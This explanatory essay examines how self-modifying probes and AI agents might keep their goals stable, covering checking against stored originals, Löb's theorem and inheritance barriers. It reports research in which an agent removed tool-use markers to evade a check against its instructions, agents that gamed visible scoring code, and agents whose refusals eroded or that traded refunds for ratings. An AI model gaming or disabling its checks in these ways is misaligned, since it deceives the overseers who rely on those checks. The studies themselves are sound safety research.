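Forethought would limit the power of minds that have learned a lot since their last check, and give the final say to minds that have hardly changed. An institution could store an AI system in its original state and start a fresh copy for each difficult decision. The fresh copy would not have drifted, and would need to learn only enough to judge the case. Systems that did routine work could return often to a tested state. For work that takes long experience, such as engineering, copies that had spent much less time on the subject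 would have to approve each new design.

One copy of a probe's mind might spend ten years studying the local ore and designing a smelter while another copy stayed in storage. The stored copy would then wake, read the proposal, consider whether offspring built that way would still survey planets, and return to its stored state.

A fresh copy's judgment depends on how it is briefed. Forethought would therefore start several copies, give each the evidence in a different order and let them compare conclusions. If the verdict changes with the order, something other than the goal is determining it. It is also a warning sign if a fresh copy, given an accurate summary of what the experienced copy wants, is sure that this breaks a rule the original never wanted to break.

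Copies can also vote. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of drifting at random, the chance that at least two drift is about 3 in 10,000. Voting does not help if one persuasive argument misleads all three in the same way.

The institution would also test its systems in simulated emergencies. A system could still pass every test and then behave badly when it saw something the testers could not produce, such as the prime factors of a very large number. Parent probes have a similar but more ordinary problem, because they cannot simulate in detail a star system that nobody has visited, and an offspring might first depart from its goal there. Tools that read the offspring's internal computations might reveal the weakness before launch, though Forethought is uncertain how readable future minds will be.

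If the checks give no clear answer, a cautious institution can pick an option that is certainly not catastrophic, or avoid the argument that caused the trouble. It could even halt philosophy or technology altogether, but a probe that halted its technology could not redesign anything. Forethought also warns that resetting and testing minds in these ways could be a serious wrong if they have moral standing.

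These proposals suit an institution with many computers and no serious rivals. For a complicated goal, Forethought leans towards one central interpreter that everyone else consults, as far as the speed of light allows. Probes thousands of light years apart could not consult anyone in time, so each would need its own interpreter and checks. The report's view that a goal could survive across the galaxy assumes each expedition is stable by itself.

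### The original program as judge

Shulman had touched on this in his 2012 blog post applying error correction to interstellar colonisation. He imagined AIs that would spread at close to top speed and start producing welfare only when they reached the most distant galaxies. This instruction might increase the data they carried by a billionth, and error-correcting codes would keep it intact.

On the forum LessWrong, Remmelt Ellen objected that this could not work for a mind that learns, because such a mind writes new code for itself and picks up errors from its surroundings that it cannot detect. Shulman replied that this overstated the codes' role in his argument. The codes "don't cover all changes that could derive from learning", he wrote, but they keep the original programs available for eons, and those programs can evaluate later changes.

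Ellen argued that Shulman's proposal was contradictory, because a probe adaptable enough to seed new civilisations would keep changing its code and so could not be checked against the original copies. He thought Shulman had confused a store of technical knowledge with a system that adapts, and he expected flexible designs to multiply faster than rigid ones. Forrest, a correspondent Ellen consulted, doubted that the stored instruction would work. It might not persist, and the probe might not recognise when to act on it. It would also be too weak to redirect everything else the probe was doing, like one person trying to command an auditorium of 100,000 shouting people.

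Any redesign changes a probe's code, so a mismatch with the original code doesn't show whether the goal has changed. But the original program can check how a new version behaves. It could give the new version 10,000 imagined situations and see whether it makes the choices the original would have made. The probe can completely redesign a part such as its smelter while the test questions stay the same, so it can adapt and still be held to a fixed standard.

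Behavioural tests can miss rare failures, which supports Ellen's wider claim that error correction cannot catch every effect of a changing system. If the new version would act against the goal in one situation in 100,000, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing 10,000 randomly chosen tests. The original must also learn about the new star and the new machinery before it can judge the new version, and that learning might change it too. Shulman allows for this when he writes that the judges would have "various degrees of learning themselves".

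Shulman's reply also assumes that the probe runs the original program and acts on its output. Error correction protects that program from damage, but it does not stop a probe from deleting the step that runs it.

The strength of Forrest's objection depends on how the probe's mind works. A single line can stop an ordinary program of a billion lines, but the founders would have nowhere to put that line in a mind with no single point of decision. His doubt about recognising the moment is harder to answer, because a probe would have to work out from uncertain evidence that no reachable galaxy lay further away.

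### Comparing with the predecessor or with the original

Small changes to a goal can add up if each redesign is checked only against the previous version. Suppose the founders want every probe to survey for 100 years before it builds offspring, and the check accepts any redesign that changes this period by at most one year. After 50 redesigns the period can fall to 50 years, and after 100 it can fall to zero. In general, with a tolerance of d, the goal can move by up to n·d after n redesigns. If each version is instead checked against the stored original, the goal stays within d of the original after any number of redesigns, so in this example every survey lasts at least 99 years.

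If each redesign were equally likely to lengthen or shorten the survey by a year, the typical change after 100 redesigns would be about ten years, rather than the maximum of 100. But probes that survey for less time can start reproducing sooner, so selection would favour lineages that drifted towards shorter surveys, even if the redesigns had no tendency in that direction.

Comparing a new version with the original works only if the original can understand the new version. The original can easily check a number of years, but it might not be able to follow the plans of a descendant that reasons with concepts it has never met. It would then have to reject every such descendant or accept some of them on trust. A compromise is to compare each version with the oldest stored ancestor that can still understand it. If an ancestor can understand versions up to ten redesigns later, then after 100 redesigns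 the survey period can have moved by at most ten years instead of 100. Forethought suggests another way to extend the range of systems that can be checked, in which several testers with more processing power check a system only slightly more capable than each of them.

The choice of test matters as much as the choice of ancestor. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a series of updates in which every step raises the measured score while the true score falls. The same could happen to a probe if it had ten planets to survey and its test counted only the surveys finished by a deadline. The original probe surveys all ten planets properly but finishes each survey slightly late, so it scores zero. The first redesign meets the deadline for one planet but fails to survey another, so it scores one and completes nine good surveys. After five such redesigns,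 the score has risen to five and the number of good surveys has fallen to five.

Comparing the fifth redesign with the original would not reveal the loss, because five is still more than zero, but a test with a later deadline would. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend using the quick test routinely and occasionally repeating it with a longer time limit. Nobody in their example is trying to cheat, and the programs only trade slow, correct work for fast work on fewer tasks.

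A lineage may also lose its goal entirely. If each redesign has a chance e of losing the goal, and nothing restores it afterwards, the chance that the goal survives n redesigns is (1 − e)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for 37 redesigns, about one for each doubling needed to fill the galaxy, and for longer lineages.

| Chance of losing the goal at each redesign | After 37 redesigns | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
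|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96 per cent | 37 per cent | 0.005 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.96 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 1 in 10 million | Over 99.99 per cent | 99.99 per cent | 99.9 per cent |

Checking each redesign lowers the chance that a probe loses its goal. If one redesign in 1,000 would lose the goal but a check catches 99 per cent of those, the chance falls to 1 in 100,000 per redesign. After 1,000 redesigns, 99 per cent of lineages would still have the goal, compared with 37 per cent without the check. This calculation treats each redesign as an independent risk, so it leaves out flaws that all probes share. If such a flaw takes effect only around a certain kind of star, many lineages could lose the goal for the same reason.

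Even a very reliable redesign process would leave some probes in a galaxy-wide population without the original goal. If probes were redesigned once per generation and each redesign had a 1 in 10 million chance of losing the goal, roughly 370,000 of the 10¹¹ probes present after 37 generations would have lost it. Whether that mattered would depend on what those probes did and how fast they reproduced.

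### Trusting a successor

A probe might try to avoid these risks by proving, before it builds an offspring, that the offspring will keep the goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced his 2013 work with Marcello Herreshoff on agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which do the same in turn. They called these tiling agents because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

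A parent probe cannot predict every decision of an offspring that reasons better than it does, because a parent that could would reason just as well. So the parent has to reason about the offspring in general terms. Researchers call this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed how hard it is to write characters smarter than their author.

Suppose the offspring will act only after proving that an action serves the goal. The parent can conclude that the offspring's actions will serve the goal if it can show that whatever the offspring proves is true. If the two use the same system of proof, the parent has to show that everything its own system proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result from mathematical logic, makes this impossible for any consistent system strong enough to do arithmetic. It states that if such a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" for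 any statement X, it can also prove X. A system that could prove this for every X would therefore prove every statement, including contradictions.

The proof uses a self-referential statement L, "if L is provable, then X is true". Suppose the system has already proved that if X is provable, then X is true. The reasoning within the system then goes as follows.

1. Assume that L is provable.
2. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, since it can check a written proof line by line.
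3. Putting L together with the fact that L is provable gives a proof of X.
4. So X is provable, and by the earlier result X is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 have shown that if L is provable, then X is true. But this is L itself, so the system has now proved L.
6. Since L is provable, X follows.

These steps work for any X. If a parent's system could prove that whatever it proves is true, the parent could take X to be "0 = 1" and prove it. It could then prove anything, including that a dangerous offspring was safe. This is the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the obstacle also affects a machine that modifies itself, because the machine cannot confirm that even its present reasoning is sound.

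One way round the obstacle is for each generation to trust a slightly weaker reasoner. A parent that uses arithmetic plus the assumption that whatever arithmetic proves is true can vouch for an offspring that uses plain arithmetic. The founders could stack 1,000 such assumptions on one another, enough for 1,000 generations, each with one assumption fewer than its parent. After that, a probe could not vouch for any offspring. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave two constructions of an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. Alternatively, the founders could forbid the probe to rewrite certain parts of its code.

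Progress since then has mostly been theoretical. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, extended the theorem to systems with limited memory and processing power, so it also applies to real, finite machines. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief face the obstacle, and proposes two that avoid it.

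Abram Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved a theorem about agents that follow updateless decision theory, meaning they choose a whole policy in advance and then keep to it. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its initial beliefs are coherent and it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. No real machine meets the second condition. An undated draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to remove it by letting the agent learn. In its main result, the advantage the agent sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero on average over many rounds. This still allows rare lapses, and a probe that changed its decision rule during one might never change it back.

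Probes may not need proofs of this kind. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that AI has advanced by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than the probabilities it assumes. A probe could accept an offspring after a million successful simulations, as an engineer accepts a bridge design. It would have a low value of e but no guarantee.

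A probe could also require a proof for each redesign, checked by a part of its code that never changes. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine of roughly this kind, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. The founders, rather than the machine, would have to trust the proof system. Moser and colleagues show that a machine that requires proof must reject infinitely many real improvements. A founder who cared most about the goal might accept missing those improvements.

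No automatic check that has to judge every possible program can avoid both accepting programs that are no better than the old one and rejecting programs that are better. If a check did avoid both mistakes, somebody could write a program that runs the check on itself and does the opposite, failing at its task if the check accepts it and succeeding if the check rejects it. Moser and colleagues prove that adding randomness to the check does not help. A time limit defeats this trick, because a program that has to run the whole check first cannot finish in time. But a time limit also hid the lost surveys in the earlier example. The theorem does not cover human reviewers, but a probe's founders may be thousands of light years away.

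### Agents that rewrite themselves

Researchers now build AI agents that can change parts of themselves. In these agents, a language model acts by writing code and using tools. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. They began with an archive that contained one coding agent. In each round, a program picked a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent read the records of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and edited its own code to add it. The offspring then attempted a set of programming tasks and joined the archive if it could still edit code.

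After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents gave themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. When the original agent did all the redesigning, progress soon slowed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour in these runs.

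In a further experiment with the same system, an agent disabled the check on its own work. The language model sometimes faked a record of using a tool, including the results, and the researchers scored agents on how well they prevented this. To detect fakes, the software inserted special markers whenever it really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool. In 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with genuine fixes. Another scored 2 after only two redesigns in its line because it had removed the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. This is close to the probe that edits its count of completed surveys. This happened with one agent in one run, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues also report that agents exploited the scoring more often when they could see the checking code.

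In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects in other self-improving agents. In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds solving software problems and writing down strategies that worked. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those notes. In another, a search procedure spent 20 rounds improving a group of agents' workflow, the order in which they produced and combined answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the agents refused or carried out, and the effect of adding a simple instruction meant to restore safety.

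| Part that changed | Measure | Before | After | After adding the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

In both experiments the language model stayed the same, but the notes and the workflow around it changed what the agent did. The improved workflow, which seemed harmless, generated three answers and combined them. It tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one. A probe that preserved its original mind bit for bit could change in the same way if it added new memories and procedures.

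The pace of change also varied. Shao and colleagues measured safety every ten steps over 200 steps in models trained on tasks they had made up, and saw a gradual decline, much like small changes adding up under a predecessor check. In one model, further safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its starting level. By contrast, a simulated customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then linked refunds to good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. This resembles the single lapse modelled by the formula (1 − e)ⁿ.

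Agents were also poor judges of designs from elsewhere, which matters for a probe that receives designs by radio. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3 per cent of the time, or 69 per cent when the request told it to assess safety first. The agents' own tools were often faulty too. After building tools for harmless tasks, agents used them unsafely in riskier tasks, or used tools that were already vulnerable, in 65.5 per cent of cases on average across eight models.

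The Darwin Gödel Machine had fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer agents, including one called Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. A founder who cared about goals over many generations might want to evaluate a redesign in the same way, though a parent probe would have to simulate the descendants.

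Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that most systems that try to improve themselves stop improving after a few rounds, and that even the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests that people wrote. Models that revise their own reasoning without outside feedback often get worse. A probe would get feedback on its smelter from the physical world, since bad steel breaks, but not on its goal, since a probe whose goal no longer involved planets could still make excellent steel.

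Like the probes, these agents edit their own code, test the edited version before using it, and pass it on without copying errors. But the comparison is limited, because the experimenters' rules, rather than the agents' own reproduction, decided which agents had offspring. The agents' habit of refusing harmful requests also came from earlier training and didn't affect the scores they were trying to raise. The experiments by Shao and colleagues therefore show what happens to a trait that nobody is checking, whereas a careful founder would check a probe's goal at every redesign.

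The agent that removed the markers was subject to a check but got round it. A more capable probe would understand its own changes better than these agents did, but it would also be better at finding such shortcuts. Hiding the checking code made cheating rarer in the experiment, but a founder could hardly rely on that. Moser and colleagues point out that hiding a check makes its flaws harder to find but does not remove them, and a probe that could inspect every part of itself would eventually find the check.

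## Ways to adapt locally without passing changes on

Even careful checks on a redesigned mind will sometimes miss a change of goal. A changed goal does much less harm if the probe doesn't pass it on to its offspring. Founders who want probes to adapt to each star but keep the lineage as designed can therefore limit what offspring inherit. There are several ways to do this, and each gives up some of the benefit of adapting.

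### Offspring built from the founders' description

In the simplest arrangement, every probe carries an unaltered master copy of the founders' description and a working copy that it may edit. After studying its star, the probe rewrites the working copy and rebuilds its factory to match. When it reproduces, it copies only the master, so its offspring reaches the next star with the founders' information and none of what the parent learned.

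A parent cannot always build what the master specifies. At a star without tungsten, it would have to give its offspring carbon-steel tools, but it could still pass on the master unedited. The offspring would at first cut at a third of the founders' speed. If the offspring found tungsten, it would make the original tools and pass those on. The change would then last one generation and never enter the master.

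In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built software lineages that work much like this. A tiny language model writes out a text, its genome. The computer runs the text as a program, which trains a new model from scratch until it can write out the genome too. The parent's weights never reach the offspring, so each generation has to be trained anew. In one experiment, every model had a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. The first model used 15.6 trillion for its own training and one trillion for each offspring, so it could make 24 offspring. If it had inherited its weights without using any of its budget, it could have made 40.

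A probe would pay for relearning in time. Suppose rebuilding takes 50 years, counting a short flight, and relearning takes 5 more. A line that inherits its learning doubles every 50 years, and a line that starts afresh doubles every 55. When the slower line has doubled 17 times, 935 years have passed and the faster one has doubled 18.7 times. If the two began with equal numbers, the faster line leads by 2^1.7, or about three to one. In general,

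lead = 2^(n × L/R),

where n is the number of doublings of the slower line, L the years of relearning and R the years of rebuilding. After 37 doublings the lead would be 13 to one. If the flight took 1,000 years, however, R would be about 1,050, and the lead after 17 doublings would be only 6 per cent. Relearning is therefore expensive for probes that hop between neighbouring stars and cheap for probes that fly far. The cost also matters more if a rival line does inherit its learning.

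Probes can still pass on changes that are not in the master description. A tool can pass its own flaw to the tools it makes, and a parent can teach its offspring by radio. In their lunar factory, Ellery and Eiben would let the machines receive messages but not send any to one another. They wanted to stop the machines from pooling their computing power, but the rule would also prevent teaching by radio. Probes under the same rule could not tell one another which engines had failed.

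Teaching may pass on less than one would expect. Hintze trained a new language model on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of output from a parent with 0.6 billion weights. The child learned to copy the genome almost exactly, but on tests of knowledge and skill it scored only about a third as far above chance as its parent. Training took about two days on a data-centre processor, and it is unclear whether longer training would close the gap. A probe teaching its offspring to smelt one ore would have far less to teach, so this is only weak evidence that lessons sent by radio would degrade.

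Enforcing the barrier between local changes and the master design is a harder problem. Hintze ran each program in a separate enclosure where it could not read its parent's files, so everything it inherited had to pass through the genome. A probe has no such enclosure, so the parent itself must keep to the master when it builds a copy, even after decades of learning that may have changed how it thinks. The barrier also does not protect the star system where the parent works from the parent's own changes, just as a cancer can kill a patient without being passed on to their children.

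### Antibodies and CRISPR

Animals and bacteria both learn to recognise infections, but only bacteria pass on what they learn through their genes. In vertebrates, white blood cells called B cells make antibodies, proteins that stick to particular shapes. As a B cell matures, it cuts its antibody genes, discards some pieces and joins the rest in one of a huge number of combinations, so different cells make different antibodies. During an infection, the few cells whose antibodies fit the invader multiply. Their descendants mutate the antibody genes further, and those that bind best multiply most. Eggs and sperm come from a separate line of cells that never rearranges these genes. A child therefore starts with the original pieces and has to build its own collection of antibodies, though antibodies from its mother's blood protect it for some months.

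Some of the B cells remain after the infection, which makes the next response faster. *How a well-adapted immune system is organized* (2014) treats this memory as a trade-off, because the number of cells is limited and the body multiplies some receptors at the expense of others. Its model also predicts that two animals facing the same infections will end up with different receptors that protect them about equally well. If probes are similar, two that learn separately might reach different but equally good designs, and losing a parent's particular solution would matter less.

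A measles outbreak in the Faroe Islands in 1846 showed the benefit and the drawback of acquired immunity. Measles had last struck the islands 65 years earlier, in 1781, and the physician Peter Panum found that none of the old people who had caught it that year fell ill again. But about 6,000 of the islands' 7,800 inhabitants fell ill, because the survivors of 1781 could not pass their immunity on to their descendants.

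Bacteria can adapt locally with CRISPR, a defence system. *Evolution of microbes and viruses* reports it in many bacteria and in most archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. The review *CRISPR* describes how it works.

1. A virus injects its DNA into the cell.
2. The cell inserts a short piece of that DNA into a particular place in its own genome.
3. It copies the stored piece into RNA, a related molecule, which serves as a guide.
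4. The guide leads a group of proteins to any matching DNA, and they disable it.

When the cell divides, both daughter cells receive the stored piece and can fight a virus that neither has met. Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues showed in 2007 that stored pieces protect a bacterium used to make yoghurt. Cells that survived a viral attack had stored new pieces of the virus, and they lost their resistance when the researchers deleted those pieces.

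The system also has drawbacks. *The size of the immune repertoire of bacteria* (2019) notes that each cell can hold only a small store of viral DNA and that the proteins take a lot of resources to make. A cell that stored a piece of its own DNA by mistake would also attack itself. *CRISPR* therefore calls the process Lamarckian where cells efficiently distinguish viral DNA from their own. This is a simple case of the ability Dawkins described, to tell good changes from damage.

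Mayer, Mora and colleagues (2015), in *Diversity of immune strategies explained by adaptation to pathogen statistics*, asked which immune strategy lets a population grow fastest. In their model, a threat that is absent in one generation appears in the next with probability α, and a threat that is present disappears with probability β, so over time the threat is present in a fraction α/(α + β) of generations. Unprotected organisms leave fewer offspring when the threat is present. Protection reduces that loss, but maintaining it uses resources even when there is no threat. The best strategy depends on how common the threat is and how long it lasts.

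| Threat | Best strategy in the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and brief | Inherit an ability to respond that costs almost nothing when idle | Antibodies |
| Common and brief | Inherit full protection that is always on | Receptors for molecules that many microbes share |
| Rare and lasting | Acquire protection on meeting the threat and usually pass it on | CRISPR |
| Common and lasting | Gain and lose protection at random, and usually pass it on | Bacteria that switch the receptors viruses use on or off |

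"Brief" here means shorter than a generation. Bacteria reproduce so fast that a virus may threaten many generations, while few strains of a vertebrate's pathogens last one vertebrate generation.

For a probe, the equivalent of a threat is a local difficulty such as a shortage of tungsten. Suppose one star in ten lacks it. If such stars are scattered at random, α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, and an offspring has a 10 per cent chance of meeting the shortage whether or not its parent did. Inheriting the parent's solution gives it no advantage. If the stars lie in clusters, α might be 0.02 and β 0.18. One star in ten still lacks tungsten, but the offspring of a probe that met the shortage has an 82 per cent chance of meeting it too. Founders who forbid inheritance would therefore lose little where shortages are scattered at random and more where neighbouring stars are alike.

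Mayer and colleagues also found that small populations did better with antibody-like strategies than with CRISPR-like ones. That would favour the master description early in an expansion, when there are few probes. But their model measures only growth, and founders might accept slower growth to protect a goal.

### A menu of forms

The founders could also write several forms of each part into the description that every probe carries, along with rules for choosing between them. A probe might use tungsten steel where there is tungsten and carbon steel elsewhere. Similarly, every female honeybee larva carries the genes for both queen and worker forms, and which one it becomes depends on how the workers feed it.

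The menu could cover many combinations of conditions without becoming very long. If ten conditions, such as the star's brightness or the supply of nickel, can each be low, medium or high, there are 3¹⁰ or 59,049 combinations. The founders need only 30 forms, three for each condition, provided that the forms work together. They might not, since a larger furnace may need a stronger frame. Testing every pair of forms for different conditions would take 405 tests, which is feasible, but some failures might appear only when three or more forms are combined.

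Ellery gives a reason to think a short menu might be enough. Several white dwarfs, the remains of dead stars, have swallowed small bodies from their planetary systems. The debris is mainly oxygen, magnesium, silicon and iron, like the asteroids and moons in our solar system. He infers that rocks form in much the same way everywhere. This is encouraging for common materials, but it doesn't settle whether a probe could reach enough tungsten.

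Probes that choose from a menu cannot invent anything, so complex new features cannot build up. Lineages can still diverge if parents pass on their settings so that their offspring need not choose. The settings would then be heritable, and those that led to the fastest reproduction would spread. To prevent this, each probe has to choose its settings from its own measurements. Where it cannot measure, it could vary at random, like the bacteria that gain and lose protection. A parent that lacked information about the next stars might give its offspring different forms, so that at least some would suit their destinations.

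The main drawback is that the founders have to foresee the conditions the probes will meet. Suppose the menu does not cover 5 per cent of stars, and a probe cannot reproduce there. A line that would have doubled each generation then grows by a factor of 1.9 instead. After 17 generations it has 42 per cent as many probes as a line that could handle every star.

### A locked core and an editable part

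Founders who want some improvements to be inherited could divide the probe's design description into two parts. A locked core would hold the goal, the design of the copying machinery and the rules on when to reproduce, and an editable part would hold the recipes for alloys, tools and mirrors. Each probe would pass on the founders' core unchanged, along with its own version of the recipes. A checksum fixed by the founders would cover only the core.

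Hintze compares a similar arrangement to the contingency loci of disease-causing bacteria, which are stretches of DNA that mutate much more often than the rest. In his experiment, the genome included 64 letters that controlled a player in a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The code that trained each offspring was written to make it vary about four of those letters. At each step, Hintze tested 20 offspring and kept one of the best players that could still reproduce. The score rose from 47.5 per cent to 100 per cent in 107 steps.

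In another experiment, the changes affected every part of the model equally. Those populations rose from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent on average and then stalled, and many died out. The two experiments differed in other ways, including how Hintze chose the parents, but they suggest that confining changes to the part that needs them helps.

Marking one part for change did not keep the rest fixed. At step 2, an accidental error outside the 64 letters doubled the computing cost of a copy. At step 97, another error left the code that varied the letters unable to write three of the twelve letters it had used. Hintze selected only for the score in the game, so selection removed neither fault. Error correction would have prevented both, so they show the risk of leaving the core unprotected.

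A locked core can also fail when every bit of it is intact. For example, a core might forbid reproduction after generation 30 while the design of the memory chip that stores the generation number remains editable. A probe short of some material might then design a simpler chip that stores the number in four bits. Four bits can count only from 0 to 15, so generation 16 registers as 0, the count never reaches 30, and the lineage never stops reproducing. This can happen without any intent to escape the limit, and a check of the core would find nothing wrong.

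Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, looked to the human body for a way to limit the number of copies a machine can make. Telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, lose 50 to 200 letters of DNA each time a cell divides, and the cell stops dividing when they become too short. A telomere that started at 10,000 letters, lost 100 at each division and stopped the cell at 5,000 would allow 50 divisions, about the limit that biologists observe. Cancer cells can get round this limit by switching on telomerase, an enzyme that adds the letters back. The mechanism that stops cells with short telomeres may still work, but the telomeres no longer shorten enough to trigger it. Ellery concludes that counters in self-replicating machines could fail in the same way, leading to runaway copying.

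The founders could move the chip design into the core, but the materials and power supply the chip depends on would still be outside it. Each addition makes the core safer but leaves less that the probe can adapt, until the whole description is locked. The founders could instead have the core test what the editable part does. For example, a probe might have to show that its counter can reach 31 before it builds an offspring. This would catch the four-bit chip, but the founders would have to anticipate each failure of this kind before launch.

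### Changes that only the founders approve

Digital signatures would let the founders keep control of the design from a distance. They would sign designs with a secret number, the private key. Every probe would carry a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. A probe that invented a better furnace could use it in its own factory immediately, but it would have to send the design home and receive a signed copy before writing the furnace into its offspring's description.

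At 1,000 light years, a request and its answer take 2,000 years in total, or four generations if each lasts 500 years. A probe that waited to reproduce would miss four doublings, leaving its line 16 times smaller than it could have been. If it kept reproducing to the old design, it would have great-great-grandchildren by the time the answer came. At 50,000 light years, the answer would take 100,000 years, or 200 generations.

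Approval therefore comes too late for most local problems, but it could work for general improvements, which stay useful longer and which the founders could broadcast to every probe at once. Reviewing the proposals would be a lot of work. If a billion probes each sent one per 500-year generation, the founders would receive about 5,500 a day.

Deputies closer to the probes would shorten the wait. With a deputy ten light years away, an answer would take 20 years plus the time for review. But each deputy would need a private key, and would be a mind far from home whose goal might drift. One corrupted deputy could sign designs that every probe would accept. Even without deputies, the system passes on the founders' changes of mind, which the first generation of founders might not have wanted.

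Ellery and Eiben's machines on the Moon would have a simpler safeguard than a signature. They need sodium and chlorine from Earth, so people on Earth could halt replication by ending the deliveries. Ellery writes that only the pair's other safeguard, error-correcting codes, would suit an interstellar probe. A signature needs no deliveries, but it works only as long as the factory still checks for it.

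Freitas and Merkle also discuss replicators that carry no description and build from instructions broadcast from outside. Such a probe would have no stored design to edit or pass on. The founders could send instructions ahead of the probes to avoid the 2,000-year wait, but they would have to rely on telescope observations of each star. Losing the signal would stop reproduction, which some founders might consider an advantage.

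### No learning after launch

The strictest option is to forbid learning by fixing the machines' neural weights. Ellery and Eiben propose this as one of six safeguards against runaway replication. The other five are to build all the machines in a central factory, control the salt from Earth, control the scarce metals mined on the Moon, stop the machines from sending messages to one another, and protect their descriptions with error-correcting codes. Fixed weights are a separate safeguard from the codes, which do not prevent learning.

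In one design, engineers train each neural network in advance, and a 3D printer builds it as an analogue circuit whose components set the weights. The designers have shown that a circuit of two neurons can steer a small robot around obstacles. They suggest the nervous system of a nematode worm, which has 302 neurons, as a possible minimum. A probe that had to run a mine and a factory would need far more neurons, so the demonstration is weak evidence about whether fixed circuits could do the job.

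Even fixed circuits need some adjustment after manufacture because their parts vary, and the circuitry that adjusts them could also learn other things. One way to limit this learning would be to store a list of inputs and correct outputs in the master description, adjust the weights until the circuit reproduced those outputs, and then permanently disconnect the adjusting circuitry. If components varied by 5 per cent, the adjustment range would need to be only slightly larger than that. New robots do something similar in the EvoSphere, a scheme for evolving robots that Ellery and Eiben describe, when they fine-tune their behaviour to their bodies in a "nursery" before they go to work.

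Ellery observes that interstellar probes need the autonomy to adapt. This is the strongest objection to fixing the weights of a probe's mind, because a fixed mind can handle only what its training covered. Fixed weights also don't correct flaws in tools or make the probes' bodies more adaptable.

Ellery and Eiben consider a middle way in which the founders shape learning instead of forbidding it. The founders could build some knowledge into the starting weights, so that later learning must start from a structure they chose. For machines that evolve, they could write a more detailed measure of success, like the one Ellery and a colleague used to evolve a planetary rover's chassis in simulation. But Ellery and Eiben doubt that anyone could keep full control this way. They write that "partial control is no control", and that it is worse than none because it creates an illusion of control.

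They offer this as a provisional judgment, and it does not apply equally to every safeguard. Nobody knows how far built-in knowledge would constrain what a mind learns over a century, so shaped learning could easily give founders false confidence. A locked core could too, since the four-bit counter passes every check of the core. A master description controls less but is easier to verify, because anyone who can read the copy in an offspring can compare it with the original bit by bit. It would still give the founders no control over what the parent did during its own lifetime. Whether partial control is worse than none also depends on what the founders would do without it. False confidence could cause the disaster if they would otherwise launch nothing, but if they would launch anyway, even an imperfect barrier to inheritance would reduce the harm that one altered probe could do.

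## Whether variants that share a goal would compete

Founders have less need for barriers to inheritance if every redesigned probe keeps the founders' goals. Probes can differ in their means, such as the material of their cutting tools, or in their goals. If a line of planet surveyors with ceramic tools spreads faster than a line with steel tools and ends up at most of the stars, the founders lose nothing and get their surveys sooner than if no probe had developed ceramic tools.

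Selection among variants threatens the founders' goal only if the variants have different goals or the designs that reproduce fastest serve their shared goal less well, as the probes with smaller telescopes did in the earlier example.

Two probes with identical goal files can still be rivals. If both files read "fill the galaxy with your own descendants", each probe wants the free stars for its own line. If both files instead read "survey every planet", neither probe cares which of them does the surveying, and the one with the worse design has a reason to adopt the better design. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how a selfish goal might turn into a shared one among emulations, which are software copies of human brains. An emulation that makes two copies of itself and cares equally about both will usually get more of what it wants if the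 copies also care about each other. A parent probe that could set its offspring's priorities would have the same reason to make them allies.

### What it costs to keep a goal

Shulman's 2012 blog post on interstellar colonisation compares two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can match the Locusts by postponing their goal until there is nothing left to compete for, so the Locusts would gain no advantage from devoting all their resources to expansion.

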